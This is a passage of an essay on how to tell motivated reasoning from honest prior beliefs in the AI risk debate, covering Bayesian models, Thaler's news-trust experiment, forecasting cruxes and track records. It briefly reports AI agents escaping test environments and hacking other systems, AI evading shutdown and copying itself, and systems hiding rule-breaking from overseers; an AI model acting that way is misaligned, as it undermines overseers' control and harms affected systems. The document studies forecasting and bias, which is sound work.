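Raising a bias is also fair when there is an *unbiased alternative*, such as drug trials run by laboratories with no ties to the manufacturer. Laing came closest to meeting this condition by asking to hear from researchers and philosophers who didn't run an AI company. But an argument about evolution doesn't become better because a philosopher makes it. An unbiased source helps more with claims that readers can't check, such as claims about what happens inside a company, but an outsider may know too little about those to replace the insider.

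One of the blog's readers proposed that accusers name the information that the other person's position may have led them to miss. A critic could tell Barnett, "You run an AI company, so you may not have seen these three cases in which a model hid what it was doing." This is more useful than "You run an AI company, so of course you think that," because it gives him something to read, and he can read it without conceding anything about his motives.

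Alexander's rules don't apply to private conversations between people who trust each other, and he thinks the most valuable use of the idea is looking for bias in oneself. He suggests that people know their own weak points better than strangers do, and that anyone with some self-awareness has probably allowed for their biases already. Pronin's experiments cast doubt on the second claim, because people who look inward for bias tend to conclude that they have less of it than others. Alexander's practical advice holds up better because it doesn't rely on introspection. He suspected that unpleasant encounters with communists had prejudiced him against communism, so he started reading more communist books and looking for the best communist arguments. A pessimist could do the same with the most careful case for the benign model, and a moderate with the most careful case against it. Neither would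 first have to work out what they want to be true.

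## Telling motivated reasoning apart from different prior beliefs

The way a person responds to new evidence may not reveal whether their reasoning is motivated. If a pessimist barely changes their view when a result favours the benign model, moderates will suspect a motive, but an honest person with a different prior could react the same way. Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has shown that if a wish acts in a certain simple way, an unmotivated person with different priors would report the same beliefs as the wishful one, both now and after any further evidence.

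### How a wish can pass for a prior

Suppose the evidence a moderate has read would justify a 3% weight on the benign model, or odds of 3 to 97. The moderate badly wants it to be true, and this wish multiplies the odds by 14, giving 42 to 97, or about 30%. A second moderate has no stake in the answer but starts at the same 42 to 97 because they put more trust in the record of earlier technologies.

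Two research results then appear. The first is twice as probable if the benign model is right, and the second is five times as probable if the pessimistic model is right.

| Weight on the benign model | Evidence with no wish | Wishful moderate | Unmotivated moderate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| After the first result | 6% | 46% | 46% |
| After the second result | 1% | 15% | 15% |

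The last two columns agree because numbers can be multiplied in any order. If the honest starting odds are O, the wish multiplies them by w, and the likelihood ratios of the new results are L₁ and L₂, then the wishful moderate ends at

(O × L₁ × L₂) × w.

Someone with no wish who starts from odds of O × w ends at

(O × w) × L₁ × L₂,

which is the same number. No later result can separate them, because it multiplies both by the same amount. A pessimist gets the same protection. If the evidence justified 30%, and a reluctance to abandon a public position divided the odds by 14, the pessimist would report 3% and afterwards update just like someone who had honestly started there.

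Why would a wish multiply the odds by a fixed factor? Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, describes a person who trades accuracy against comfort. Each possibility i has a probability qᵢ that the person would give it with no wish, and a value vᵢ for how much they like believing it. They settle on the probabilities pᵢ that maximise

Σ pᵢvᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first sum is the comfort the belief provides. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the belief has strayed from the honest one. It is zero when the two agree, so it works as a penalty for self-deception. Little's theorem is that exactly one belief achieves the maximum:

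pᵢ = qᵢe^vᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼe^vⱼ.

This is easy to check with only two worldviews. Let the benign model have a value of v and the pessimistic one zero. Each unit of probability shifted to the benign model adds v in comfort, and adds a penalty equal to the logarithm of the ratio of reported to honest odds on that model. The person stops shifting when the two are equal, so the reported odds are the honest odds multiplied by e^v. A factor of 14 corresponds to a v of about 2.6.

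Little points out that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with e^v in place of the likelihood. The wish acts like one more piece of evidence, which is also how Herd expresses bias.

The theorem assumes a finite list of possibilities, comfort that rises in proportion to the probability given to each one, and this particular penalty for straying. For the match to last as evidence comes in, the wish must also stay at the same strength and not affect how the person interprets each new result. Real people may well break those last two conditions. If a researcher's career depends more on an AI company every year, their wish for the benign model to be true may grow too. The defensive pessimist described earlier misread each result, multiplying the odds by 1.2 when it should have doubled them.

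A wish of that kind changes how fast someone updates, so an observer who knew how fast the person should update could detect it. With the poker chips the observer would know, because nobody disputes that the likelihood ratio of a red chip is 1.5. But people can disagree about how much more likely researchers are to catch a deceptive AI system if the benign model is right. A pessimist who says 1.2 may sincerely think that today's systems deceive clumsily and would get caught in either case. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that even an observer who knows someone's belief before and after some news can't tell whether the change was rational without knowing how strong the evidence was.

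They think wishful thinking that affects only priors is nearly impossible to detect with any study design, but less harmful in the long run, because people with different priors will converge given enough shared evidence. Ten independent results that each doubled the odds on the benign model would raise an honest prior of 3% to 97%, and a prior that wishful thinking had inflated to 30% would rise to 99.8%. This is less reassuring for AI, where much of the decisive evidence may come only after someone has built the systems.

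### Distrust without a wish

James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a parallel argument about climate change in 2019. Republicans in the United States are much less likely than Democrats to believe that human activity is a main cause of warming, and a popular explanation is that they reject evidence they dislike. Druckman and McGrath reviewed the research and concluded that it fitted another explanation equally well, in which people try to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. Someone who distrusts climate scientists and someone who dislikes their conclusions will both be unmoved by a new report, so their reactions to it can't show which explanation is right.

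Such distrust can be rational. *Reasoning about climate change* explains that if a source contradicts much of what someone believes about a subject, they may reasonably think the source is more likely to be unreliable than they are to have been wrong about nearly everything.

For example, suppose an AI company reports that its new monitoring method works on more capable systems. Before the report, a moderate thought this was 70% likely and a pessimist thought it was 10% likely. Both thought the company was 50% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable company would make this claim half the time whether or not it was true. After reading the report, the moderate should raise their trust in the company to 58%, and the pessimist should lower theirs to 17%. Both began with the same opinion of the company, read the same report and followed Bayes' rule, but the pessimist now thinks the company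 is probably unreliable.

Motivated reasoning can lead people to distrust a source, just as different prior beliefs can. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), Little considers a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she has abused her office. The reader has no feelings about the newspaper, but comes to think less of it because it's easier to go on admiring the politician if the newspaper is biased. Similarly, a moderate attached to the benign model might come to see campaigners as hysterical, and a pessimist attached to doom might come to see every company's safety report as public relations. The fact that pessimists distrust the companies is therefore, by itself, little evidence of motivated reasoning.

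One way to tell the two apart is to measure people's prior beliefs before showing them any evidence. *Reasoning about climate change* cites work that did this while studying whether more reflective people judge evidence in a more partisan way. The apparent link disappeared once the researchers took prior beliefs into account. More reflective people just relied more on what they already believed. This suggests that prior beliefs, rather than motivated reasoning, may explain some of the bias that Taber and Lodge found among their most knowledgeable students, although political knowledge differs from a habit of reflection.

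Researchers could run the same kind of test with AI. They could ask people how likely a monitoring method is to work, show them all the same study of it, and check whether employees of AI companies rate the study differently from outsiders who gave the same estimate. A difference would support the charge that careers bias judgment. Finding no difference would not rule it out, because a salary could already have shaped the employees' earlier estimates, and adjusting for those estimates would remove that effect from the comparison.

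### Changing the motive and keeping the evidence

Another approach is to keep the evidence the same and vary what people want it to show. The legal scholar Dan Kahan recommends this in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, after rejecting two designs that were common in the field. In one, researchers show people evidence against their view and count it as bias if they don't change their minds. But people may accept the evidence and hold the same view less firmly, or may have heard it all before. A pessimist who is unmoved by a new essay has often seen its argument many times. In the other design, each side gets different unwelcome evidence, and nobody knows whether the two sets are equally strong.

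Kahan prefers to give everyone the same piece of evidence and vary which side it helps. In a 2012 experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a video of a demonstration. They told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay soldiers. Viewers' sympathy for the supposed cause affected whether they thought the protesters had turned violent.

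Kahan's method separates motivated reasoning from confirmation bias more clearly than older designs did. But critics such as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object that changing a political label can change people's expectations as well as their wishes. A viewer might honestly believe that one kind of protester is more often violent, and so be more likely to interpret a blurry shove by that kind of protester as violence. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a valid test has to manipulate the motive itself, and that earlier studies had not done so cleanly.

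Giving people a personal stake comes closer to separating motives from priors. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) used a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. Most people pick cards that could confirm the rule and miss one that could refute it. Participants did far better when the rule implied that they would die early. The motive improved their reasoning because solving the puzzle requires looking for counterexamples. Similarly, a moderate who dreads catastrophe might find real flaws in the argument that it is likely. Priors could still play some part, since people may look harder for exceptions to a rule they find implausible.

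#### Changing the order

Little and Nunnari used a different property of rational updating. Since likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order, people who end up with the same information should reach the same belief, whatever order they received it in. A motive can make the order matter, because people can read arguments selectively to favor a side only if they already know which side they want to win.

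In the first of two experiments, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw an argument about each measure and the names of some politicians on either side, in random order. They rated arguments that matched their existing view about 10 points higher out of 100, and their own party's endorsement affected them more than twice as much as a favourable argument did. Both results looked like bias, but people who sincerely think their party supports better policies would respond the same way. Randomizing the order allowed a cleaner test for a partisan motive. The order made no detectable difference, so this test found no sign of one.

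The second experiment dropped the party labels and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Being assigned a side is no evidence about whether a measure is good. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those told to argue for the measure were still about 7 points more likely to say they would vote for it than those told to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among people who learned their side before reading.

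This political result follows the same pattern as the lawsuit experiment described earlier. About half of the extra difference seemed to build up while people were reading, although Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis. Their planned test of whether people remembered helpful information better found no clear effect.

Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing. If so, the same applies to well-known moderates and pessimists, who also argue in public for a living. But people in the AI debate mostly chose their side after forming a view, and nobody can go back and have them read the arguments first. A researcher who found that the most active debaters held the most lopsided views would therefore not know whether the arguing or the lopsided views came first.

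#### Comparing real facts with hypothetical ones

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave one group a fact relevant to a political issue and asked what they now believed. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what they would believe if it were true. People claimed to be quite open-minded about the hypothetical. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, the real facts changed people's beliefs less, especially when the facts were unwelcome.

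A pessimist might likewise say that they would give the benign model 20% if a monitoring method caught every deception planted in a large test, then give it only 5% when a method was reported to have done so. This would be embarrassing, but it would not prove motivated reasoning. The 20% answer takes the result as given, whereas a real report may be wrong, and the pessimist in the earlier example had an honest reason to doubt the company that published it.

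### Thaler's trust-in-news experiment

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) found a way to make a report equally believable to everyone before they read it, so that honest distrust could not explain why people judged it differently. The good-news experiment described earlier, which found no general bias towards believing that the world is going well, used the same method. Here Thaler applied it to politics, where people have strong prior beliefs.

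Earlier experimenters had given people news of known accuracy and compared their updating with the correct answer. Thaler lists three such studies in which good news had more effect than bad news, and five that did not find this. In similar political research, *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct answer, with little sign that they used their ability to defend their party. People in such experiments tend to underreact to all news, which makes a small bias hard to see, so Thaler used messages from which a rational person should learn nothing.

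In one question, participants learned that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate for 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the answer to be high and Democrats would like it to be low. As in the good-news experiment, participants first gave their *median* guess, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged how far to trust its source. Thaler chose the source at random from True News, which was always right, and Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants earned more on average by giving their true median and an honest judgement of the source.

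Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and then reads that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the answer is above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 60. By guessing 60, the Republican has given each case a 50% chance. The message is therefore equally probable from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and the Republican should trust the source exactly as much as before.

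The same holds for a Democrat who guesses 45. The 15-point difference between their guesses may come from honest priors, old motives or bad memory, but the cause doesn't matter because each of them gets a message about their own guess. In the monitoring report example, trust diverged because the moderate found the claim likely and the pessimist did not. In Thaler's design, each person hears a claim that they consider as likely to be true as false.

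Ordinary confirmation bias can't explain a difference in trust between the two messages either, since neither agrees with the participant's belief more than the other. Nor can a general tendency to update too little. If Republicans still trust the "greater" message more than the "less" message, and Democrats do the opposite, motivated reasoning is the most likely explanation.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 participants who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, they rated welcome messages 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than unwelcome ones (standard error 0.6). The gap appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the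 United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. A preregistered replication on new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. This happened because their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction they liked, so Fake News messages, which always pointed away from the truth, often pointed further in that direction. The half of participants who could revise their guesses followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, although neither kind gave them any information.

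The method relies on people giving their true median. If Republicans had first guessed below theirs, perhaps without thinking hard, they would have been right to find "greater" more believable. Thaler found the same gap among people whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess, and no sign that people misstated their guesses to earn more money. Participants also spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), so further thought probably did not favour either kind of message.

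Average trust was about 57%, so a gap of 9.1 points means that welcome messages got roughly 62% and unwelcome ones 53%. A gap of this size would result if wanting an answer to be true multiplied its odds by about 1.2 each time. One such shift would raise a 3% weight on the benign model to 3.6%, and about 14 in the same direction would raise it to 30%. People who follow AI closely see far more than 14 pieces of news, but the experiment can't show whether these shifts add up over years or fade between one piece of news and the next.

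### A version for moderates and pessimists

To run the test on the AI debate, researchers would need numerical questions with known answers that participants could not look up, and the two camps would have to prefer different answers. Researchers might arrange with an AI company to hold back a test result for a few weeks, then ask: "In what percentage of test runs did the company's newest system break a rule and hide it from its overseers?" If the charges are right, moderates want this number to be low because that would fit the benign model, and pessimists want it to be high because that would vindicate their warnings.

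Suppose a moderate guesses 10% and a pessimist guesses 40%. Each then gets a message about their own guess and says how much they trust its source. The researchers would repeat this over many questions, including some neutral ones for comparison. They could recruit people like the sceptical and concerned forecasters who took part in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

| Message moderates trust more | Message pessimists trust more | Most natural reading |
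| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | Higher | Each camp favours news that suits its worldview, as both charges predict |
| Lower | Lower | Both camps want AI to be safe, and for pessimists this outweighs any wish to be proved right |
| Lower | Neither | Evidence for the charge against moderates only |
| Neither | Higher | Evidence for the charge against pessimists only |
| Higher | Higher | Both camps lean towards alarming news, perhaps to avoid disappointment or because their work depends on the danger |
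| Neither | Neither | No sign that a wish affects how either camp handles new information |

The second row would be the hardest to reconcile with the accusation that pessimists want to be right about doom. It would also support Herd's impression that most pessimists are strongly tempted by good news.

The study could be small. If answers varied as much as those in Thaler's study seem to have, 100 people in each camp answering ten questions each would give a standard error of about 1.7 points per camp, small enough to detect a nine-point gap. For one person answering ten questions, the standard error would be about 17 points. The test could therefore provide evidence about moderates or pessimists as a group, but it couldn't show that a particular researcher or campaigner was biased.

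Many people in this debate know Bayes' rule well, and some would notice that the message is uninformative and answer 50% every time, which would make them look unbiased whatever they wanted to be true. They would also know that critics would quote any gap against their side, and this would give them a stronger reason to hide a bias than a small cash prize would give them to report honestly. Pessimists might lower their first guesses to appear reasonable, and then find "higher" more believable even if they didn't want it to be true. Asking for a range as well as a guess, as Thaler did, would catch some of this.

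A gap would show that a motive affects how people treat new facts about AI systems, but not how much the motive has changed the weight they give the benign model. Researchers can't test that directly, because a source can only lie about an answer that somebody already knows, and nobody yet knows whether the benign model is right.

Finding no gap in trust between the two messages would be even harder to interpret. In Thaler's model, a wish distorts belief each time a message arrives, whereas in the simple case of Little's result it does so once and the effect then looks like a prior. Suppose the evidence justified a guess of 25%, but a wish had long ago pulled a moderate's guess down to 10%. The moderate now sincerely thinks the answer is as likely to be above 10% as below it, so they trust both messages equally and pass the test. The experiment could show that people don't distort new information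 to suit their wishes, but a wish might still have shaped the beliefs they started with.

Feedback would help explain any gaps that do appear. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports that partisans at first favoured information from their own side, but learned to trust accurate sources from either party once they could see who had been right. They learned less well when a source's reliability was more uncertain. Researchers could tell moderates and pessimists the true answer after every question, and repeat the test with named sources such as an AI company and a campaign group. Honest distrust should then fade as a source proved accurate. Distrust that persisted after a long run of correct answers would be much harder to attribute to a prior.

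## What forecasts, track records and career changes can show

Nobody can run Thaler's experiment on the past fifteen years of the AI debate, but the people in it have published forecasts, some of which have since been tested by events. Some of them have also given up jobs that gave them a reason to favor one view.

### Updates promised in advance

People accused of updating too little can usually reply that the evidence was weak, unless they said beforehand how much it would change their estimate. They commit to a likelihood ratio when they state what their estimate would be if a question resolved yes and what it would be if it resolved no, and anyone can then check whether they keep to it.

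The Forecasting Research Institute collected promises of this kind in April and May 2023. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the field. For eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum. They also met in pairs by video every two weeks, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views during these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

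The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly changed their forecasts. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously that spring, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

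The usual charges of motivated reasoning don't explain this apparent stubbornness on both sides well. The superforecasters were generalists with no obvious career in AI to protect, yet their group gave the lowest estimates. The published report doesn't name any participants, so no outsider could have held a change of mind against them. Both groups had also listened to each other. In a survey at the end, each listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did.

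The remaining disagreement came mostly from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as theorists expect. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Rosenberg and colleagues, citing Kunda among others, leave open how much of the disagreement comes from motives.

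The two groups came much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They differed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The later date could reflect a wish to avoid dread, since a disaster four centuries away may be quite bearable, but it could also reflect an honest belief that technology takes a long time to change the world.

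Scholars outside AI also often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with an opponent on a disputed question. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that the survey classed as complicated.

#### What the participants promised

The main product of the eight weeks was a list of *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Most of them will have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good one with invented figures. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. These figures are consistent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, average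 out to the present one:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

If they expected to end up lower on average, they should lower their estimate now.

The promise also shows how strong they think the evidence would be. An estimate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 6.2% is odds of about 1 to 15, so they have promised to divide the odds of catastrophe by about 5 if the answer is yes. If it is yes and they then report 15%, they have divided the odds by only 1.9, and an observer can see that they fell short without having a view about AI.

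Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Little's model used as the penalty for self-deception. Here it measures how far an answer would move a person's estimate. In the example, the divergence is 0.123 after a yes and 0.006 after a no, or about 0.029 on average. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would produce a divergence of 0.562 on average, so the question is about 5% as informative as certainty. For the median concerned participant, the most useful question on the list was also roughly 5% as informative as certainty. For the median sceptic, the figure was nearly 10%.

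The table shows some of the real promises. Each figure is a group's median estimate of the risk by 2100, given a yes or no answer to the question. The median can come from a different person for each answer, so a row need not average out to the group's starting estimate.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
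| Have at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, halved their estimates? | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Do experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
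| Has AI solved one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics? | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of important news, which is a sensible reason to follow someone whose judgement one trusts. But a person who mainly wanted to agree with their friends would also say they would change their mind if their friends did.

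The question about copying and shutdown was expected to narrow the disagreement most. In the report's worked example, a sceptic puts the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant puts it at 22.9%. A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, because it would alarm the concerned participant far more than the sceptic. A no would narrow it to about 19. Given a 22% chance of a yes, the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure, put it at 21.5. By either calculation, the question should close only about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if the answer were no.

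#### Checking whether people keep their promises

One of the questions appears to have resolved already. Its list of mathematical problems included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI in November 2026. For the question to resolve formally, a panel would still have to agree that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. The result is a poor test of anyone's honesty, though, because neither group had said it would change its forecast much. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20%, the same as in May 2023. The sceptics had also thought an AI solution more likely than the concerned group had (20% against 10%).

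The question about copying and shutdown would be a better test for the sceptics, who promised a tenfold increase, but it may be harder to settle. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A concerned participant may think this comes close to a yes, but a sceptic can answer that the question requires evaluators to find three specific abilities, and hacking alone doesn't establish them.

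In 2023, one of the sceptics gave several reasons why even a yes might not be alarming. For example, the abilities might only just meet the definition, and people would probably strengthen their safeguards in response. Because this participant gave those reasons beforehand, they are part of the promise, but if another sceptic first thinks of them after a yes, they look more like the excuses Tetlock heard from political experts whose predictions had failed.

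The published estimates end in May 2023, so only a new survey of the same 22 people could show who has since reacted as they said they would. There were already signs during the project that people are poor judges of how they will react. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some then lowered them considerably because of the attention governments were paying to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. This participant responded more than expected to good news, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge against pessimists were true, although a person at 60% is not a pessimist of Soares's kind.

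Promises to change one's mind are especially unreliable when made in haste. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions. One of these asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, and the median concerned participant said that if both happened, their estimate would rise to 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed about an hour, the answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. With more thought, some participants may have decided that early disasters would frighten people into acting.

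So a broken promise can have innocent causes. The promise may have been careless, the event may have fit the wording but not been what anyone had in mind, or other news may have since pointed the other way. If people are biased, the cause could be a wish for a particular conclusion to be true, ordinary confirmation bias, or the general tendency to update too little seen in the poker chip experiments.

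Suppose an observer starts with a 25% chance that a participant is moved by a wish, a 25% chance that they have only confirmation bias, and a 50% chance that they have neither. Suppose also that people with either bias break a large promise 60% of the time, and people with neither do so 30% of the time. If the participant breaks a promise, the chance that they are biased rises from 50% to 67%. The chance that they are moved by a wish rises only from 25% to 33%, because people with only confirmation bias break promises just as often.

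Keeping a promise doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either. Someone whose wish now acts like a prior, as in Little's result, will make honest promises and keep them all even though that prior is distorted.

### Who has been right so far

If a wish distorts how someone thinks about AI, it could also make their forecasts less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament, held the year before the collaboration. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

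The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy scores are therefore little help in deciding which group to trust about 2100.

However, the test was not demanding. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. A real link between bias and accuracy could easily go undetected in such data.

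The groups did differ on AI itself. The institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
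| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the other group did. The combined ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour if the outcomes were independent, but the true figure is much lower because a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. This is still evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI was progressing.

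A wish for a quieter future doesn't easily explain why the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, because both they and the experts overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A general expectation that technology moves fast would have made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen, whatever they were hoping for.

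#### Errors about speed

The pattern continued after the tournament. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all groups had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so by the most, and AI experts by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

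The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, had been slightly too optimistic. Predicting fast progress helps them raise money, while superforecasters have no comparable financial stake. Yet anyone who had dismissed the leaders' forecasts as salesmanship and relied on the superforecasters would have been further from the truth. The superforecasters' record also shows that a group can repeatedly make the same error without any member wanting its forecasts to be true.

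Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can also change quickly. According to Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast on the subject, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models many people came to expect transformative AI very soon, but in the second half of 2025 they swung back and expected it even later than they had originally. Whatever caused these changes, the people involved were not simply defending a date they had announced.

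Pessimists deserve credit for being right about speed if they expected rapid AI progress when others did not. But the speed of progress should change the weight on the benign model only if the benign and pessimistic models implied different chances of it. For example, if a moderate gives the benign model 30%, and progress this fast had a 60% chance under both models, the weight should stay at 30%.

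| Why the moderate expects AI to turn out well | Chance of such fast progress on that view | Weight on the benign model afterwards | Overall chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes | 20% | 12.5% | 87% |
| Researchers will find AI systems easy to align | 60% | 30% | 72% |

A moderate of the first kind who stays at 30% has ignored evidence against their view. A moderate of the second kind has no reason to change their estimate, and a pessimist who accuses them of denial has mistaken a forecast about mathematics tests for one about whether AI systems will obey. Published estimates rarely explain which benign model a person is using, so an observer usually can't tell which kind of moderate they are.

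More accurate forecasts about alignment itself, such as how often new systems will deceive their overseers, would be more useful, but even those might leave the central disagreement open. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which discusses how to design forecasting tournaments, warns that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve.

### When the incentive changes

A change in someone's incentives might reveal a motive directly, because a belief that depends on a salary should weaken when the salary stops. Promises and accuracy cannot reveal a motive directly. Several people at AI companies changed jobs or spoke publicly about the risks in the autumn of 2026, and both sides can find support in what they said.

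Coxon, whom Bengio quoted in his letter, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports the resignation. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

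#### Statements against interest

Lawyers have long treated a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker's own interests, as more believable than an ordinary statement, because people don't usually harm themselves by saying something they think is false.

A likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. Suppose that 20% of AI company employees who think the risk is above 10% would say so in public, and that only 1% of those who think it is lower would say the same. Those who believe the statement are then 20 times as likely to make it, so hearing it would raise the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50% to about 95%. If 90% of believers and 30% of non-believers at an organisation that campaigns against AI would make the same statement, the ratio would be three, and hearing it would raise the probability from 50% to only 75%.

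These numbers bear on whether employees are sincere, but an employee who sincerely believes that the risk is above 10% can still be wrong because of a bias. Hubinger's estimate does show that a person can work at an AI company without thinking, or saying, that the danger is negligible. It is one case, and there is no record of employees who hold the same view but keep quiet.

It is also unclear how far the estimate went against Hubinger's interest. A company that sells AI might prefer its staff not to talk about extinction, but an estimate somewhat above 10% also suits a safety researcher's job, which depends on the danger being both serious and manageable. An employer would welcome the added judgement that current models are low-risk, so that judgement deserves less of the extra credit given to statements against interest. A pessimist could accept that Hubinger is sincere and still suspect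 that an unbiased estimate would be 60%.

A pessimist would be speaking against interest by lowering their estimate of the risk. If Soares announced that the risk was only 50%, the damage to his reputation would make the announcement unusually credible. The concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 are a weaker example, because the report withheld their names and the change did little harm to their public reputations.

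#### Why resignations are hard to read

Coxon and Robinson gave up well-paid jobs, which makes it credible that they believe their own criticisms. But people usually resign because they have already changed their minds, so the two probably became critical while they were still being paid. The order of events therefore doesn't support the idea that giving up the salary improved their judgement.

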